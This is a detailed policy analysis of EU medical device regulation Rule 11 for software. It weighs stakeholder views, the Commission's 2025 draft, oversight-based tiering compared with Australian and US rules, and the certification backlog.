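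The case is also weaker for software that deals with minor complaints. If the worst outcome of an error is a few more days of an itchy rash, even a million such errors may not justify annual audits by a notified body. ESIP partly allows for this. In its summary, it asks for notified body oversight where software "performs clinically relevant functions", rather than of all medical software, but it doesn't say which functions are too trivial to count.

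### Doctors and patients are less united than insurers

Doctors' organisations favour a lighter rule. The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME), which represents national medical associations, proposed changes to many parts of the Commission's reform. On Rule 11, its *Proposed amendments to the Commission’s Proposal for a targeted revision* (2026) keeps the Commission's new text, which starts from Class I. It would also exempt updates to standalone software from new assessment by a notified body if they don't materially change the risk to patients. CPME opposes looser evidence rules for high-risk devices, so it is not against strict regulation in general.

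German research and university medicine bodies are more critical of the present rule. Their joint paper, TMF's *Revision der MDR / IVDR* (2025), says the rule's classification of software is not adjusted to risk. In a later joint statement, TMF (2026) welcomes the aim of moving more software into lower classes but objects that the Commission's draft would leave almost no software in Class I.

The insurers fear the opposite result from the same draft. It puts software in Class I by default, and in a higher class if the output is for a critical, serious or non-serious situation. The opening words read as a general move to Class I, but the exceptions seem to cover every situation. DSV calls this an unresolved contradiction and is particularly worried that makers of the health apps German insurers reimburse could face much lower demands for testing and evidence.

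Patients' groups want strong checks, but neither EPF nor IDF Europe takes a position on Rule 11 in its response to the reform, so it would be a stretch to count them as supporters of Class IIa for most software. EPF asks for strong oversight throughout a device's life. IDF Europe says that "post-market surveillance cannot replace rigorous pre-market assessment", though it is arguing there for more expert review of new Class IIb and III devices. Doctors and consumer groups agree more readily on a related issue. BEUC's *The AI Act must keep regulating AI-embedded medical devices* (2026), a joint letter that organisations of doctors, pharmacists and hospitals also signed, opposes taking devices out of the AI Act.

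CPME justifies lighter treatment of updates by saying that a medical professional remains ultimately responsible for the decision. That may be true of a program that a hospital doctor consults alongside scans and blood tests, but not of a mole app that people use at home, where the patient decides whether to see a doctor.

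## The case that Rule 11 places too much software in the upper classes

Device makers and the European Commission accept that some clinical software needs outside review, but they object that Rule 11 requires it for nearly all such software. As a result, they argue, a program's class is no longer a good guide to how dangerous the program is. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a new Rule 11 that places software in Class I by default. Critics of the draft, including companies that share its aim, doubt that its wording would leave much software in that class.

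### One class for chemotherapy and hay fever

Under the present guidance, a program that ranks chemotherapy options for a cancer patient and an app that tells someone with hay fever when to take a tablet are both in Class IIa. Both makers need a notified body and face the same minimum schedule of audits and safety reports. A hospital buyer or a national authority with little time therefore can't tell from the class which product deserves a closer look.

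The guidance puts six of the nine combinations in its grid in Class IIa, two in IIb and one in III. The law firm Gleiss Lutz writes that virtually no medical device software is in Class I under the current rule. Class III may contain almost no software either. *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a position paper from COCIR, the trade association for medical imaging and health IT, reports that the EU's device database listed only three Class III software products in April 2026. All three are used to program implanted nerve stimulators, and they are in Class III because the implants are, not because of Rule 11.

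That count is probably too low, since the Commission is making the database compulsory in stages. But if it is roughly right, software regularly falls into only two of the four classes, and notified bodies seem to rarely apply "may cause death" literally. The complaint is then mostly about the line between Class I and Class IIa.

Makers also object that the law treats software more strictly than hardware that does the same job. COCIR points out that hardware for diagnosing melanoma would be in Class IIb at most, under Rule 10, while software for the same purpose can be in Class III. Class III devices generally require a clinical investigation, which COCIR considers a poor way to test diagnostic software because a study of existing records may give stronger evidence.

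The numbers partly support this. If one photographed mole in 500 is a melanoma, as in the earlier illustration, a study that needs 100 melanomas has to follow 50,000 moles. A developer could get photographs of 100 confirmed melanomas from hospital archives far more quickly. But clinicians took those photographs, and they chose which moles were worth photographing. Testing an app on them would show how well it recognises melanoma in good photographs, but not how well it works for someone using a phone at home in poor light.

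### Where reviewers spend their time

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) counts 51 notified bodies designated under the MDR and calls several of the law's requirements disproportionate to the risks. In an accompanying staff paper, the Commission argues for a clearer distinction between lower-risk and higher-risk devices, notably for software. Notified bodies could then concentrate on the products that most need their expertise.

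Suppose reviewers have 1,000 days for 100 programs, 80 for minor complaints and 20 for serious disease. If they divide their time evenly, each program gets ten days. If the makers of the 80 certify their own products, the reviewers can spend 50 days on each of the other 20, or finish sooner and start on the next company in the queue.

In practice, reviewing time isn't fixed. Notified bodies charge fees and can hire more reviewers, and there are many more of these bodies than when the MDR took effect. They can also spend longer on a difficult file than on an easy one. But the law sets minimums, such as the yearly audit, that they can't skip even for a hay fever app. So the argument about scarce reviewers is strongest for the early years of the MDR, but part of it would still hold if there were plenty of reviewers.

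Patients can lose out from too much review as well as too little. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, summarises the Commission's evaluation of the device rules, which found unnecessary costs, bottlenecks, legal uncertainty and delays in patients' access to devices. If a small company gives up on a useful migraine app because it can't afford a notified body, patients avoid the app's errors but also lose its benefits. This loss is even harder to see than a missed melanoma, since the product doesn't exist.

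The size of the problem for software remains unclear. The staff paper estimates the savings from many of the Commission's other proposals, including €1.1 billion a year from ending routine re-examination of technical files. But the European Commission writes that it cannot reliably quantify the savings from the classification changes. Its discussion of those changes also omits how many programs would move to a lower class, which is a significant gap in the case for rewriting the rule.

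### What counts as low risk

The European Commission wants to move software to a lower class if its risk comes mainly from "information provision rather than direct patient management". This is a weak dividing line because it describes nearly every diagnostic program, including a mole app.

The staff paper also states that the new classes would not affect patient safety, because they would suit the risk of the devices. But whether they would is the point in dispute. In February 2026, Commission official Nada Alkhayat said the Commission had also taken into account a greater focus on surveillance after sale, RAPS reported. Such surveillance would help with a program that crashes, but much less with one that wrongly reassures people, because that harm is so hard to trace.

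The case is much stronger for software that deals with minor health complaints. An EU presentation to IMDRF (2026) describes the aim as "avoiding automatic up-classification where patient impact is limited", where up-classification means moving a product into a higher class. Hardly anyone disagrees with this in principle. Even ESIP, the insurers' association, doesn't ask for outside review of all medical software.

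People are more likely to disagree about which products are minor. COCIR gives seasonal allergies as an example of a non-serious situation. It takes other examples from IMDRF, including software that predicts migraines, helps manage cholesterol or detects nystagmus, an involuntary movement of the eyes. Nystagmus is often harmless but can be a sign of a stroke, so a program that detects it could matter a great deal to a few users. The headache app that misses a brain haemorrhage presents the same difficulty.

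### The text proposed in December 2025

The Commission published its draft on 16 December 2025. The new rule covers software whose output confers a clinical benefit and serves to diagnose, treat, prevent, monitor, predict or alleviate a disease or condition, or to compensate for one. Such software is in Class I unless one of these exceptions applies, as COCIR reproduces them:

| What the maker intends the output for | Class |
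|---|---|
| A critical situation, with a risk of causing death or an irreversible decline in health | III |
| A serious situation, with a risk of causing a serious decline in health or an operation | IIb |
| Driving clinical management in a critical situation | IIb |
| A non-serious situation | IIa |
| Driving clinical management in a serious situation | IIa |
| Informing clinical management in a critical or serious situation | IIa |

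The draft uses the IMDRF grid's terms "drive" (guide the next step) and "inform" (supply background), but doesn't name the grid's third level, treating or diagnosing. Three of the exceptions mention only the patient's situation, and it is unclear which software they cover.

Those three exceptions may apply only to software that treats or diagnoses, because the draft deals separately with software that drives or informs clinical management. If they instead apply to every kind of output, many products would meet two exceptions at once, and implementing rule 3.5, which the Commission leaves unchanged, would put them in the higher of the two classes.

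The table below shows the class under the current guidance, then under the proposed text. Where the readings differ, the narrow one comes first.

| Patient's situation | Treat or diagnose | Drive clinical management | Inform clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III → III | IIb → IIb or III | IIa → IIa or III |
| Serious | IIb → IIb | IIa → IIa or IIb | IIa → IIa or IIb |
| Non-serious | IIa → IIa | IIa → I or IIa | IIa → I or IIa |

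The narrow reading moves two cells to Class I and leaves the other seven where they are, while the broad reading moves four cells up and none to Class I. A mole app that claims to detect melanoma stays in Class III under both readings, but a version that only sorts moles by urgency is in Class IIb or III.

The broad reading gives the same result as a literal reading of the current Rule 11, under which only the possible harm counts. The dispute could therefore continue under the new law.

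COCIR also finds the words "risk of causing" unclear, because the risk could come from the output, the disease or the patient's situation. If it comes from the disease, nearly any cancer software carries a risk of death. If it must come from the output, software might avoid Class III when a doctor would easily spot its mistakes.

Some smaller changes in wording could matter as well:

- **Monitoring:** The present rule never puts software that only monitors above Class IIb. The new text treats monitoring like any other purpose, so an intensive care program could reach Class III.
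- **Forwarding:** The present rule covers software that "provides" information, which the Hamburg court took to include passing on a patient's photographs. The new one covers software that generates an output. The maker of a simple forwarding app would have a better argument that the rule doesn't apply to it.
- **Speech aids:** The app that turns symbols into speech is one of the guidance's two examples of Class I software. It compensates for a condition, so on the broad reading it would move up to at least Class IIa.
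- **Clinical benefit:** COCIR fears that this phrase would bring in software that merely controls other devices, which rule 3.3 already covers.

### Would anything be left in Class I?

Even the narrow reading of the draft leaves seven of the nine cells in Class IIa or above. Some commentators first took the draft as a large deregulation, which is understandable because it begins with Class I. *Most SaMD to be reclassified as MDR Class 1*, an article by the consultancy deGrandson, predicted that the vast majority of medical software would go into Class I and no longer need a notified body. That could happen only if most products were in the other two cells, which cover software that guides or informs care for minor complaints.

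Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They accept the lower classes for driving and informing in critical and serious situations, but they read the exception for non-serious situations as covering all software, so all nine cells would keep their present class. They expect Class I to remain rare and think rule 3.5 makes this more likely. COCIR goes further and writes that Class I "appears not possible" under the proposed rule.

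These two sources are not fully independent. Koen Cobbaert, who co-wrote the first, works at Philips, which makes the kind of imaging equipment whose manufacturers COCIR represents. The two papers also word some of their points very similarly. But other organisations have raised the same problem, including TMF and DSV, which would like more review. Bitkom's *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2026), a paper from Germany's digital industry association, calls for a rule that prevents systematic up-classification.

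The critics are right that the text can leave Class I empty, but two points support the narrow reading. The broad reading makes the phrases about driving and informing pointless, since a stricter exception would nearly always override them. It also defeats the default at the start of the rule. The Commission presumably meant the final exception to cover software that treats or diagnoses in a non-serious situation. If so, legislators could fix the problem by adding those words. Without them, a company that relied on the narrow reading would risk the same kind of injunction as Dermanostic.

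Both COCIR and Freyer and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that the reform moves the vague distinction between informing and driving to the boundary of Class I, where a mistake matters more. But under the proposed wording, the distinction changes a product's class only in critical situations, where it separates IIa from IIb.

On the narrow reading, the boundary of Class I would instead depend on whether software diagnoses or treats a minor complaint. An app that tells users they have hay fever would be in Class IIa, and one that suggests asking a pharmacist about an allergy test could be in Class I. This line is vague as well, and a maker could cross it by changing a sentence in the instructions. So the critics' worry is reasonable, although they apply it to the wrong pair of terms.

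The draft also follows old guidance. The Commission's staff paper refers to N81, IMDRF's 2025 paper on software risk, but the categories in the proposed rule come from N12, published in 2014. Freyer and colleagues explain that N81 considers a wider range of factors, such as how autonomously the software works, whether users can understand its output, who uses it and where, and how the maker handles changes. These factors would distinguish a mole app used at home from the same software in a dermatology clinic, which the grid does poorly. But a long list of factors is harder to turn into a short legal rule than a grid is. COCIR proposes basing the classes on one of these factors, oversight by a health professional.

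### A lighter Class IIa

The same package would make Class IIa less demanding, which matters if most software stays there. The European Commission proposes to:

- let notified bodies audit companies with a good record every two years instead of every year;
- end the routine re-examination of technical files after certification, so that notified bodies look again only when they have a reason to;
- drop the assessment of design from the review of Class IIa files;
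- let a maker agree a plan for future changes with its notified body in advance, and then make those changes without further approval.

Gleiss Lutz adds that certificates could become valid indefinitely, with periodic reviews, instead of for at most five years.

These changes would reduce the harm that over-classification does to makers, even if the new Rule 11 failed. The plan for future changes would especially help software companies, which would otherwise have to seek approval for one major update after another. The proposal about design is worrying for those who want outside review, because a program has no sterile packaging or moving parts, and much of what can go wrong with it is in its design. Keeping most software in Class IIa, as ESIP demands, would achieve less if the notified body no longer examined the design part of the file.

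### Settling disputes about class

The European Commission says that national authorities often settle disputes about a product's class without coordinating. An allergy app could therefore be in Class I in one country while a near-identical competitor is in Class IIa in another, and both companies could sell across the EU.

The draft would write into law the "Helsinki procedure", an arrangement through which national authorities consult each other about doubtful products. Freyer and colleagues trace it to changes in Article 4 of the MDR and to three new articles, 4a, 51a and 51b. If the allergy app's maker claimed Class I and its notified body insisted on Class IIa, the dispute would go as follows:

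1. The maker or the notified body asks the competent authority, which is the national regulator, to clarify the app's class.
2. The authority can ask an expert panel for its opinion. These panels already give scientific and clinical advice on devices, and the Commission wants to broaden their expertise and their advisory role.
3. The European Medicines Agency, which runs the panels' secretariat, helps the national authorities coordinate their views.

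This should make decisions more consistent, at least where the dispute is medical. A panel of neurologists is well qualified to judge whether nystagmus is a serious situation, but not whether "in a non-serious situation" covers all software or only software that diagnoses and treats, which is a legal question for the Court of Justice.

Somebody also has to start the procedure, and a company that certifies its own product has little reason to ask an authority whether it has chosen too low a class. In the Hamburg case a competitor objected, but Freyer and colleagues do not list competitors among those who can ask for clarification. If the reform did move much more software into Class I, more companies would be certifying their own products.

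### Where the legislation stands

The reform has had broad political support. The European Parliament called for an urgent revision of the MDR in October 2024, and nine member states, including France and Germany, set out their priorities a month later. The European Economic and Social Committee (2026), an advisory body, welcomed the Commission's proposal in April by 191 votes to none, with four abstentions. The vote covered the whole package, of which Rule 11 is a small part.

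The public health committee is in charge of the proposal in Parliament. Oliver Schenk, the member steering it through as rapporteur, had produced a draft report by the beginning of July. The German pharmaceutical association Pharma Deutschland welcomed many of the report's changes in a press release of 2 July, *Medizinprodukte-Verordnung* (2026). Freyer and colleagues took the draft report into account and still expected Class I to stay nearly empty. One of the changes they describe would let notified bodies take part in the expert panels' discussions.

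The committee voted on 3 December 2026. It is not yet clear whether any of the changes RAPS mentions alter Rule 11. TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, warned on the day of the vote that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Some of its members are notified bodies, which have a commercial interest in more checks, though that doesn't make the warning wrong.

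The full Parliament plans to vote in December 2026, and the Council does not appear to have adopted a position yet. Both must agree on the same text before the rules can change. When the proposal came out, Covington's *European Commission Announces Long-Awaited Proposal to Simplify EU Medical Device Regulations* (2025) advised companies not to expect new rules before the end of 2026. Freyer and colleagues now think adoption is likely in 2027 or 2028.

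This timing is awkward for companies that still sell self-declared software under the transition rules, because those rules already required them to sign an agreement with a notified body. A company with an app for a minor complaint may therefore be paying for a Class IIa certificate that it will no longer need, depending on how legislators word the exception for non-serious situations.

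## The case for tiering by human oversight

COCIR, the imaging and health IT association, wants software classified by how serious the patient's situation is and whether a health professional oversees the output, rather than by whether the software informs or drives a decision. If a mole app wrongly labels a melanoma as harmless, a dermatologist who reviews the result can overrule it. But if only the person with the mole sees the result, nobody may notice the mistake until the cancer has spread.

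The current rules barely take human oversight into account. *Responsibility and Regulation* (McGarry, Crabtree et al., 2024) quotes an interview with a software specialist at a device regulator, who said the rules deal with automation only through "broad concepts like whether you are informing or driving treatment". That is one person's view, but it fits the text of Rule 11, which mentions neither the user nor anyone who checks the output.

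### COCIR's two proposed rules

COCIR offers a main proposal and a simpler fallback that omits Class III. Both start from Class I and keep the critical, serious and non-serious situations of the Commission's draft.

| | Critical | Serious | Non-serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main proposal, without oversight | III | IIb | I |
| Main proposal, with oversight | IIa | IIa | I |
| Fallback, without oversight | IIb | IIb | I |
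| Fallback, with oversight | IIa | IIa | I |

COCIR prefers the fallback. It kept Class III in the main proposal to make negotiation easier, because the Commission's draft includes that class. It argues that software usually harms people indirectly, and says it knows of no market for standalone software as dangerous as the riskiest implants.

Software for hospital doctors would drop the most in risk class. COCIR's examples for Class IIa include programs that help radiologists find signs of colon cancer on CT scans, detect strokes on MRI scans or predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from patient records. Under the current guidance, a program that diagnoses a critical disease is in Class III even if a doctor uses it. The change may be smaller in practice, because notified bodies seem to put very little software in Class III. COCIR's members would gain from this rule, since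 they sell mainly to hospitals and clinics.

COCIR would keep software for patients in a higher class unless a professional oversees it. It assigns Class IIb to programs that predict asthma attacks, detect irregular heartbeats from a wearable or calculate insulin doses if patients use them alone, and Class IIa if a professional oversees them.

In the main proposal, the clause for software with oversight includes the risk of surgery, but the clause for serious situations without oversight omits it. Read literally, an unsupervised program whose errors could cause only unnecessary surgery would be in Class I, and adding a doctor to oversee it would move it up to Class IIa. The omission is presumably a slip, because COCIR's side-by-side comparison with the Commission's draft includes surgery in both clauses.

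### The mole app for a patient and for a dermatologist

Under COCIR's main proposal, an app that looks for melanoma in smartphone photographs is in Class III if patients use it alone and in Class IIa if a dermatologist oversees the results, even if the code and the photographs are identical. The current Rule 11, read literally, does not make this distinction.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as oversight. COCIR accepts two forms. A professional "in the loop" reviews each output and can reject it, like a doctor who must approve every dose a program calculates. A professional "on the loop" supervises the software over time rather than confirming each output, for example by using a dashboard that shows whether its accuracy is drifting.

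A dermatologist on the loop would do little for users of a mole app. Suppose the maker sells the app to the public and hires a dermatologist to watch a dashboard. The dermatologist might notice blurred photographs or a sudden fall in the number of high-risk ratings. But the dashboard wouldn't show that a user with a melanoma had believed the app's low-risk rating and never seen a doctor. COCIR says oversight must be "real and effective, not merely nominal or retrospective", which might rule out this arrangement. If so, COCIR's own dashboard example is hard to justify, at least for diagnosis.

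SkinVision's arrangement falls between these two forms, because dermatologists corrected results up to 48 hours after users had seen them. Two days rarely matter with a mole, so this could reasonably count as oversight, provided users read the correction. The same delay would make an app that detected strokes useless. A rule based on oversight would therefore have to specify how soon the professional must step in, which COCIR's "timely" does not do.

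### What IMDRF added in 2025

COCIR takes the idea of oversight partly from IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), the paper known as N81. The grid in IMDRF's earlier paper, N12, uses only the seriousness of the situation and the importance of the information. N81 describes many more features that can affect risk, including:

- how independently the software works, from output that a doctor merely considers to output that takes effect with nobody involved;
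- how well users can follow its reasoning, from a visible decision tree to a black box;
- whether the user is a layperson, a nurse, a family doctor or a specialist, and whether they use it at home or in a clinic;
- when the output arrives in the course of care, and whether a later step would catch an error;
- where the data come from, since the maker of an app has no control over changes to someone else's smartwatch;
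- who controls updates, and whether the software can change itself.

N81 doesn't assign classes or weight these features. IMDRF also warns that fixed categories may not suit every kind of user or disease. Freyer and colleagues recommend that the Commission and the Medical Device Coordination Group reflect N81 in the material that explains the new law.

IMDRF's N81 supports COCIR in one respect. It notes that experts have no agreed method for calculating how often software will fail. It suggests assuming that the software does fail and then, if possible, estimating the probability of harm from other factors. Under this approach, a maker can't argue for a lower class by promising a low error rate, and it matters a great deal whether somebody would catch the error.

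But N81 also contradicts part of COCIR's argument. COCIR defends oversight as a way to control risk and says it reflects residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. According to N81, regulators should categorise software before taking risk controls into account, not by residual risk. This makes sense because an outside reviewer's job includes checking whether the safeguards work. If a safeguard lowers a product's class, the product gets less review because of a safeguard that nobody has checked yet.

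COCIR could answer that the intended user is part of the product's definition, not a safeguard added later. That is convincing for a program that only dermatologists can buy, but much less so for an app that the public uses while a doctor watches a dashboard.

### How Australia separates patients from professionals

Australia has used a similar test since February 2021. The TGA's *Regulatory changes for software based medical devices* (2024), a guide from the national regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, sets out these classes for software that diagnoses disease or screens for it:

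| Disease or condition | The software gives the diagnosis | A relevant professional makes the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Could cause death or severe decline without urgent treatment, or is a high risk to public health | III | IIb |
| Otherwise serious, or a moderate risk to public health | IIb | IIa |
| Anything else | IIa | I |

Involving a professional lowers the class by one step in every row. COCIR's main proposal lowers it by two steps in critical situations, one in serious situations and none in non-serious ones.

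In the TGA guide's melanoma example, software that analyses a photograph of the skin is in Class IIb if the maker offers it only to relevant professionals, and in Class III if anyone can use it. (The guide's text for the second case refers to heart scans instead of skin photographs, apparently by mistake, but the principle is clear.) The mole app is therefore in Class III for patients under both systems. For dermatologists, it is in Class IIb in Australia and would be in Class IIa under COCIR's rule.

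Australia applies the same split to software that recommends treatment. A program that specifies bypass surgery after analysing a heart scan is in Class III, while one that recommends the surgery to a cardiac surgeon is in Class IIb. It doesn't split monitoring software this way. The TGA puts an AI program that follows a patient's recovery from shingles in Class I whether or not a professional oversees it, because its information wouldn't show that anyone was in danger.

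The word "relevant" makes the test stricter, because the professional must have the right expertise for the disease. For certain cancers, the guide calls for an oncologist, so a family doctor doesn't count. The professional also must not rely solely on the software. COCIR asks for a "qualified" professional but doesn't say whether a family doctor would qualify to oversee a melanoma app.

Australia's test is fairly easy for an inspector to check. In the melanoma example, the instructions name the professional user and the maker sells only to specialist facilities. An inspector could confirm both from the manual and the customer list. These documents would show that a dermatologist receives the output, but not that the dermatologist examines the mole before agreeing with it.

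Australia exempts some software for professionals from registration. According to the TGA's *Understanding clinical decision support system software regulation*, a company may supply software it believes meets the exemption criteria, but must notify the regulator within 30 working days of supplying it. The company must still meet the basic safety requirements and report adverse events. When the TGA consulted on this exemption in 2024, it listed complaints that some users found the term "clinical decision support" confusing, and that companies had wrongly applied the exemption to diagnostic tests on samples.

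The exemption apparently excludes AI, even when a clinician is in charge. The Medical Republic's *How the TGA can enable safe AI in healthcare*, which argues for extending the exemption to these tools, reports that the regulator restated the exclusion in January 2026. So Australia doesn't accept a clinician's involvement as a substitute for outside review of AI.

### The American exemption for software that doctors can check

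In the United States, a similar test decides whether some software is a medical device at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
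3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The mole app is a device whether the patient or the dermatologist reads the result, because it analyses an image and so fails the first criterion. The FDA gives a nearly identical example, a program that uses an image to determine whether a skin lesion is malignant. The patient version also fails the third criterion because its user isn't a professional.

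By contrast, a program that ranks chemotherapy drugs for a doctor may not count as a device in the United States. The FDA's example uses the patient's diagnosis and demographics to search a database of clinical studies, then provides the full reports of the best matches with a summary of how strong each study is. In the EU, the Medical Device Coordination Group puts a similar program for patients with a BRCA mutation in Class IIa, which requires assessment by a notified body.

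The fourth criterion is more specific than COCIR's definition of oversight. The FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language which data the software uses, how they developed and tested it, and which data are missing for the individual patient. One of its examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The user is a professional with plenty of time, but the program doesn't fully disclose its inputs, whether the test data were independent of the development data, or what most influenced each recommendation. The FDA regards it as a device because the doctor can't check the basis of its advice.

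The FDA also considers urgency. In its view, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can't meet the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. The agency says it won't enforce the device rules against a program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from ordinary medical information, but it will regulate the same program if it predicts a cardiac event in the next 24 hours.

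Commentators differ on how much the 2026 guidance changed. The FDA published it on 6 January and made a minor correction on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider the changes more than minor and find it unusual that the agency made them without public comment. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) states that many existing policies remain and that this is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. A doctor's review still doesn't remove the need for regulation, at least for the mole app.

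### Do professionals catch the errors?

Oversight reduces harm only if the professional notices when the software is wrong. The main reason to doubt that they will is automation bias, which the FDA defines as people's tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system. A doctor may follow bad advice or fail to act because the software didn't prompt them to.

The mole app shows how much depends on this. In the earlier illustration, the app missed one melanoma in ten and so gave false reassurance for one photograph in 5,000. Suppose a dermatologist working alone also misses one melanoma in ten. If the dermatologist's errors are unrelated to the app's, the two together miss one melanoma in 100, or one photograph in 50,000. If the dermatologist always accepts the app's answer, the rate stays at one photograph in 5,000 and the oversight achieves nothing. Real dermatologists would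 be somewhere in between, and the moles that the app gets wrong might also be harder for them.

COCIR gives no figure for how often professionals correct wrong outputs, although its proposal depends on it. The FDA supports its claim that automation bias increases under time pressure with a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference, which is weak evidence about doctors using modern AI. To justify a reduction of two classes, COCIR would need experiments that show doctors deliberately wrong advice from current software and compare them with doctors who see none. Without such evidence, Australia's reduction of one class is easier to defend, though it too is a matter of judgement.

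COCIR would also lower the class most where oversight is likely to be weakest. In its main proposal, oversight moves software for critical situations from Class III to IIa. Its examples include detecting strokes and predicting sepsis, where doctors may have only minutes to act. The FDA keeps stroke and sepsis alarms under device regulation because it considers them time-critical. COCIR's rule does keep a notified body involved, but that doesn't explain why oversight by a rushed doctor should lower the class more than oversight by an unhurried one.

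Another problem arises when software decides which cases a doctor sees. IMDRF describes a program that searches patient records for signs of prediabetes and shows a doctor everyone above a threshold. The doctor can reject any case on the list but isn't told about the patients below the threshold. IMDRF considers the overall risk fairly low, partly because prediabetes isn't urgent and other information from routine care could reveal it.

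The same design would be more dangerous for melanoma. Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 photographs and the app shows the dermatologist only the 100 that look most suspicious. The dermatologist can correct every false alarm but won't see a melanoma among the other 900. A rule based only on whether a professional reviews "the output" could put this app in Class IIa, even though no one reviews its worst errors.

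IMDRF concludes that a trained user doesn't by itself mean more or fewer hazards. It compares two versions of a program that tracks heart failure, one for patients alone and one that doctors also see. Doctors can interpret the trends better than patients, but the second version has to present the information properly to two very different groups.

### Who would check that the oversight is real?

COCIR answers many of these objections by saying that oversight must be clinically meaningful and that outsiders can audit it. An authority can ask whether a professional reviews the output before anyone acts, whether that person can override it, and whether anyone monitors the software's performance and misuse. COCIR considers these questions more concrete than whether software "informs" or "drives" a decision.

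They are more concrete, but the class would still depend on what the maker intends. A company could write that a professional should review every result, just as it can now write that its software only informs. COCIR criticises the Commission's draft for giving makers this freedom, but its own proposal needs some protection against the same problem.

A notified body could provide part of that protection. In COCIR's grid, oversight only moves products from Class III or IIb to IIa, never to Class I, so these products still need an outside reviewer. That reviewer can test whether the software waits for a doctor's approval, but it can't easily tell whether the doctor looks at the mole before clicking "approve", because it audits the manufacturer and not the clinic. Usage records would help, since a dermatologist who approved 300 results in ten minutes can't have reviewed them properly.

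Under COCIR's rule, nobody would have to verify human oversight for Class I software, because software for non-serious situations is in Class I whether or not a human oversees it. But nobody would check the company's claim that the situation is non-serious. A company could put its own migraine app in Class I, and no notified body would review how the app handles a headache caused by a brain haemorrhage.

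The gap is wider in Australia and the United States, where a professional's involvement can put software in the lowest class or remove it from normal device regulation. A company that thinks its program meets the FDA's four criteria can treat it as a non-device. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation. But if a company concludes from its own test that users can, no device reviewer has to read the results before doctors use the program.

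## Did the higher classes cause the shortages and withdrawals?

Critics of Rule 11 say it has driven useful software off the European market. It has probably driven some off, because a company whose program moves from Class I to Class IIa must pay and wait for a notified body that it didn't need before. But there is no reliable estimate of how much software Europe has lost this way, and makers faced three other changes at about the same time. The MDR required more evidence in every class, put a common end date on certificates issued under the old directives, and started with too few notified bodies.

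Rule 11 covers only software, so it can't have caused shortages of catheters or children's implants. According to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025), 61 per cent of European hospital pharmacists reported shortages in their hospitals. Software can't run out of stock, though, so if hospitals can't get a program, its maker has withdrawn it from Europe or never launched it there.

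### How the queue formed

Under the MDR, even long-established notified bodies had to apply for designation again. The European Commission found that the process took 1,041 days on average, though it took 745 for the most recent bodies. The COVID-19 pandemic delayed the process further by disrupting audits.

The table below comes from *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies. The first column of figures covers every body designated under the MDR. The other two are running totals for Team-NB's members, which were 41 of the 52 bodies in 2025.

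| Year | Designated bodies | Applications so far | Certificates so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | 1,661 | 180 |
| 2021 | 25 | 4,666 | 892 |
| 2022 | 36 | 9,615 | 2,439 |
| 2023 | 42 | 14,539 | 4,873 |
| 2024 | 50 | 20,935 | 9,683 |
| 2025 | 52 | 25,978 | 13,953 |

The Commission also pays for a regular survey of all notified bodies. By the end of February 2026, the 52 bodies had received about 32,000 applications and issued about 18,000 certificates, according to the latest results in the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). The difference between these figures isn't the number of applications still waiting, because more than 9,700 of the applications were for changes to existing certificates, makers had withdrawn some of the others, and one application can lead to several certificates.

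The outlook was worst in 2022. That November, *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing* (McCarty, 2022) reported that more than 17,000 certificates issued under the old rules were set to expire by May 2024. By October 2022, notified bodies had issued only 1,990 certificates under the MDR and were adding about 150 a month, a pace that would have produced fewer than 3,000 more by the deadline. They sped up a great deal, but had still issued only 8,900 in total by June 2024.

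Software that moved out of Class I added to the 17,000, because its makers had self-certified it and had no old certificate to expire. It was probably a small part of the queue. Svempe (2026), in *Impact of the new European medical device regulation on digital health manufacturers*, found 691 email addresses for software makers in the EU's device database. Of the 35 companies that answered a survey, 15 had moved a product up from Class I. If that share is typical, up-classification added about 300 companies to the queue, compared with the 13,619 clients that notified bodies had at the end of 2025.

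This estimate is rough because registration in the database was still voluntary, and the real number could be several times higher. But even 1,200 companies would be less than a tenth of the clients. Up-classified software was probably delayed by the queue much more than it added to it.

### Why lawmakers extended the deadline in 2023

Svempe's (2024) literature review, *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*, recounts the warnings that came before the extension. In late 2022, chief executives of device companies wrote that many existing devices would miss recertification and might disappear permanently. CPME, the doctors' organisation, told the Commission's president that up to 75 per cent of devices were at risk in some countries. The health commissioner, Stella Kyriakides, proposed more time at a meeting of ministers that December, and the extension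 became law in March 2023.

Nobody can check the 75 per cent forecast, because the extension removed the deadline it was about. The threat was to devices of every kind, and the reasons for the extension (too few reviewers, unprepared makers and the risk of shortages) weren't specific to software. The extension shows that the EU planned the transition badly, but it is little help in judging whether Rule 11 puts software in the right class.

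Makers had to apply by 26 May 2024 to keep the extra time, and that deadline itself caused a rush. Notified bodies received 5,563 applications in the four months to June 2024 and only 2,502 in the following eight.

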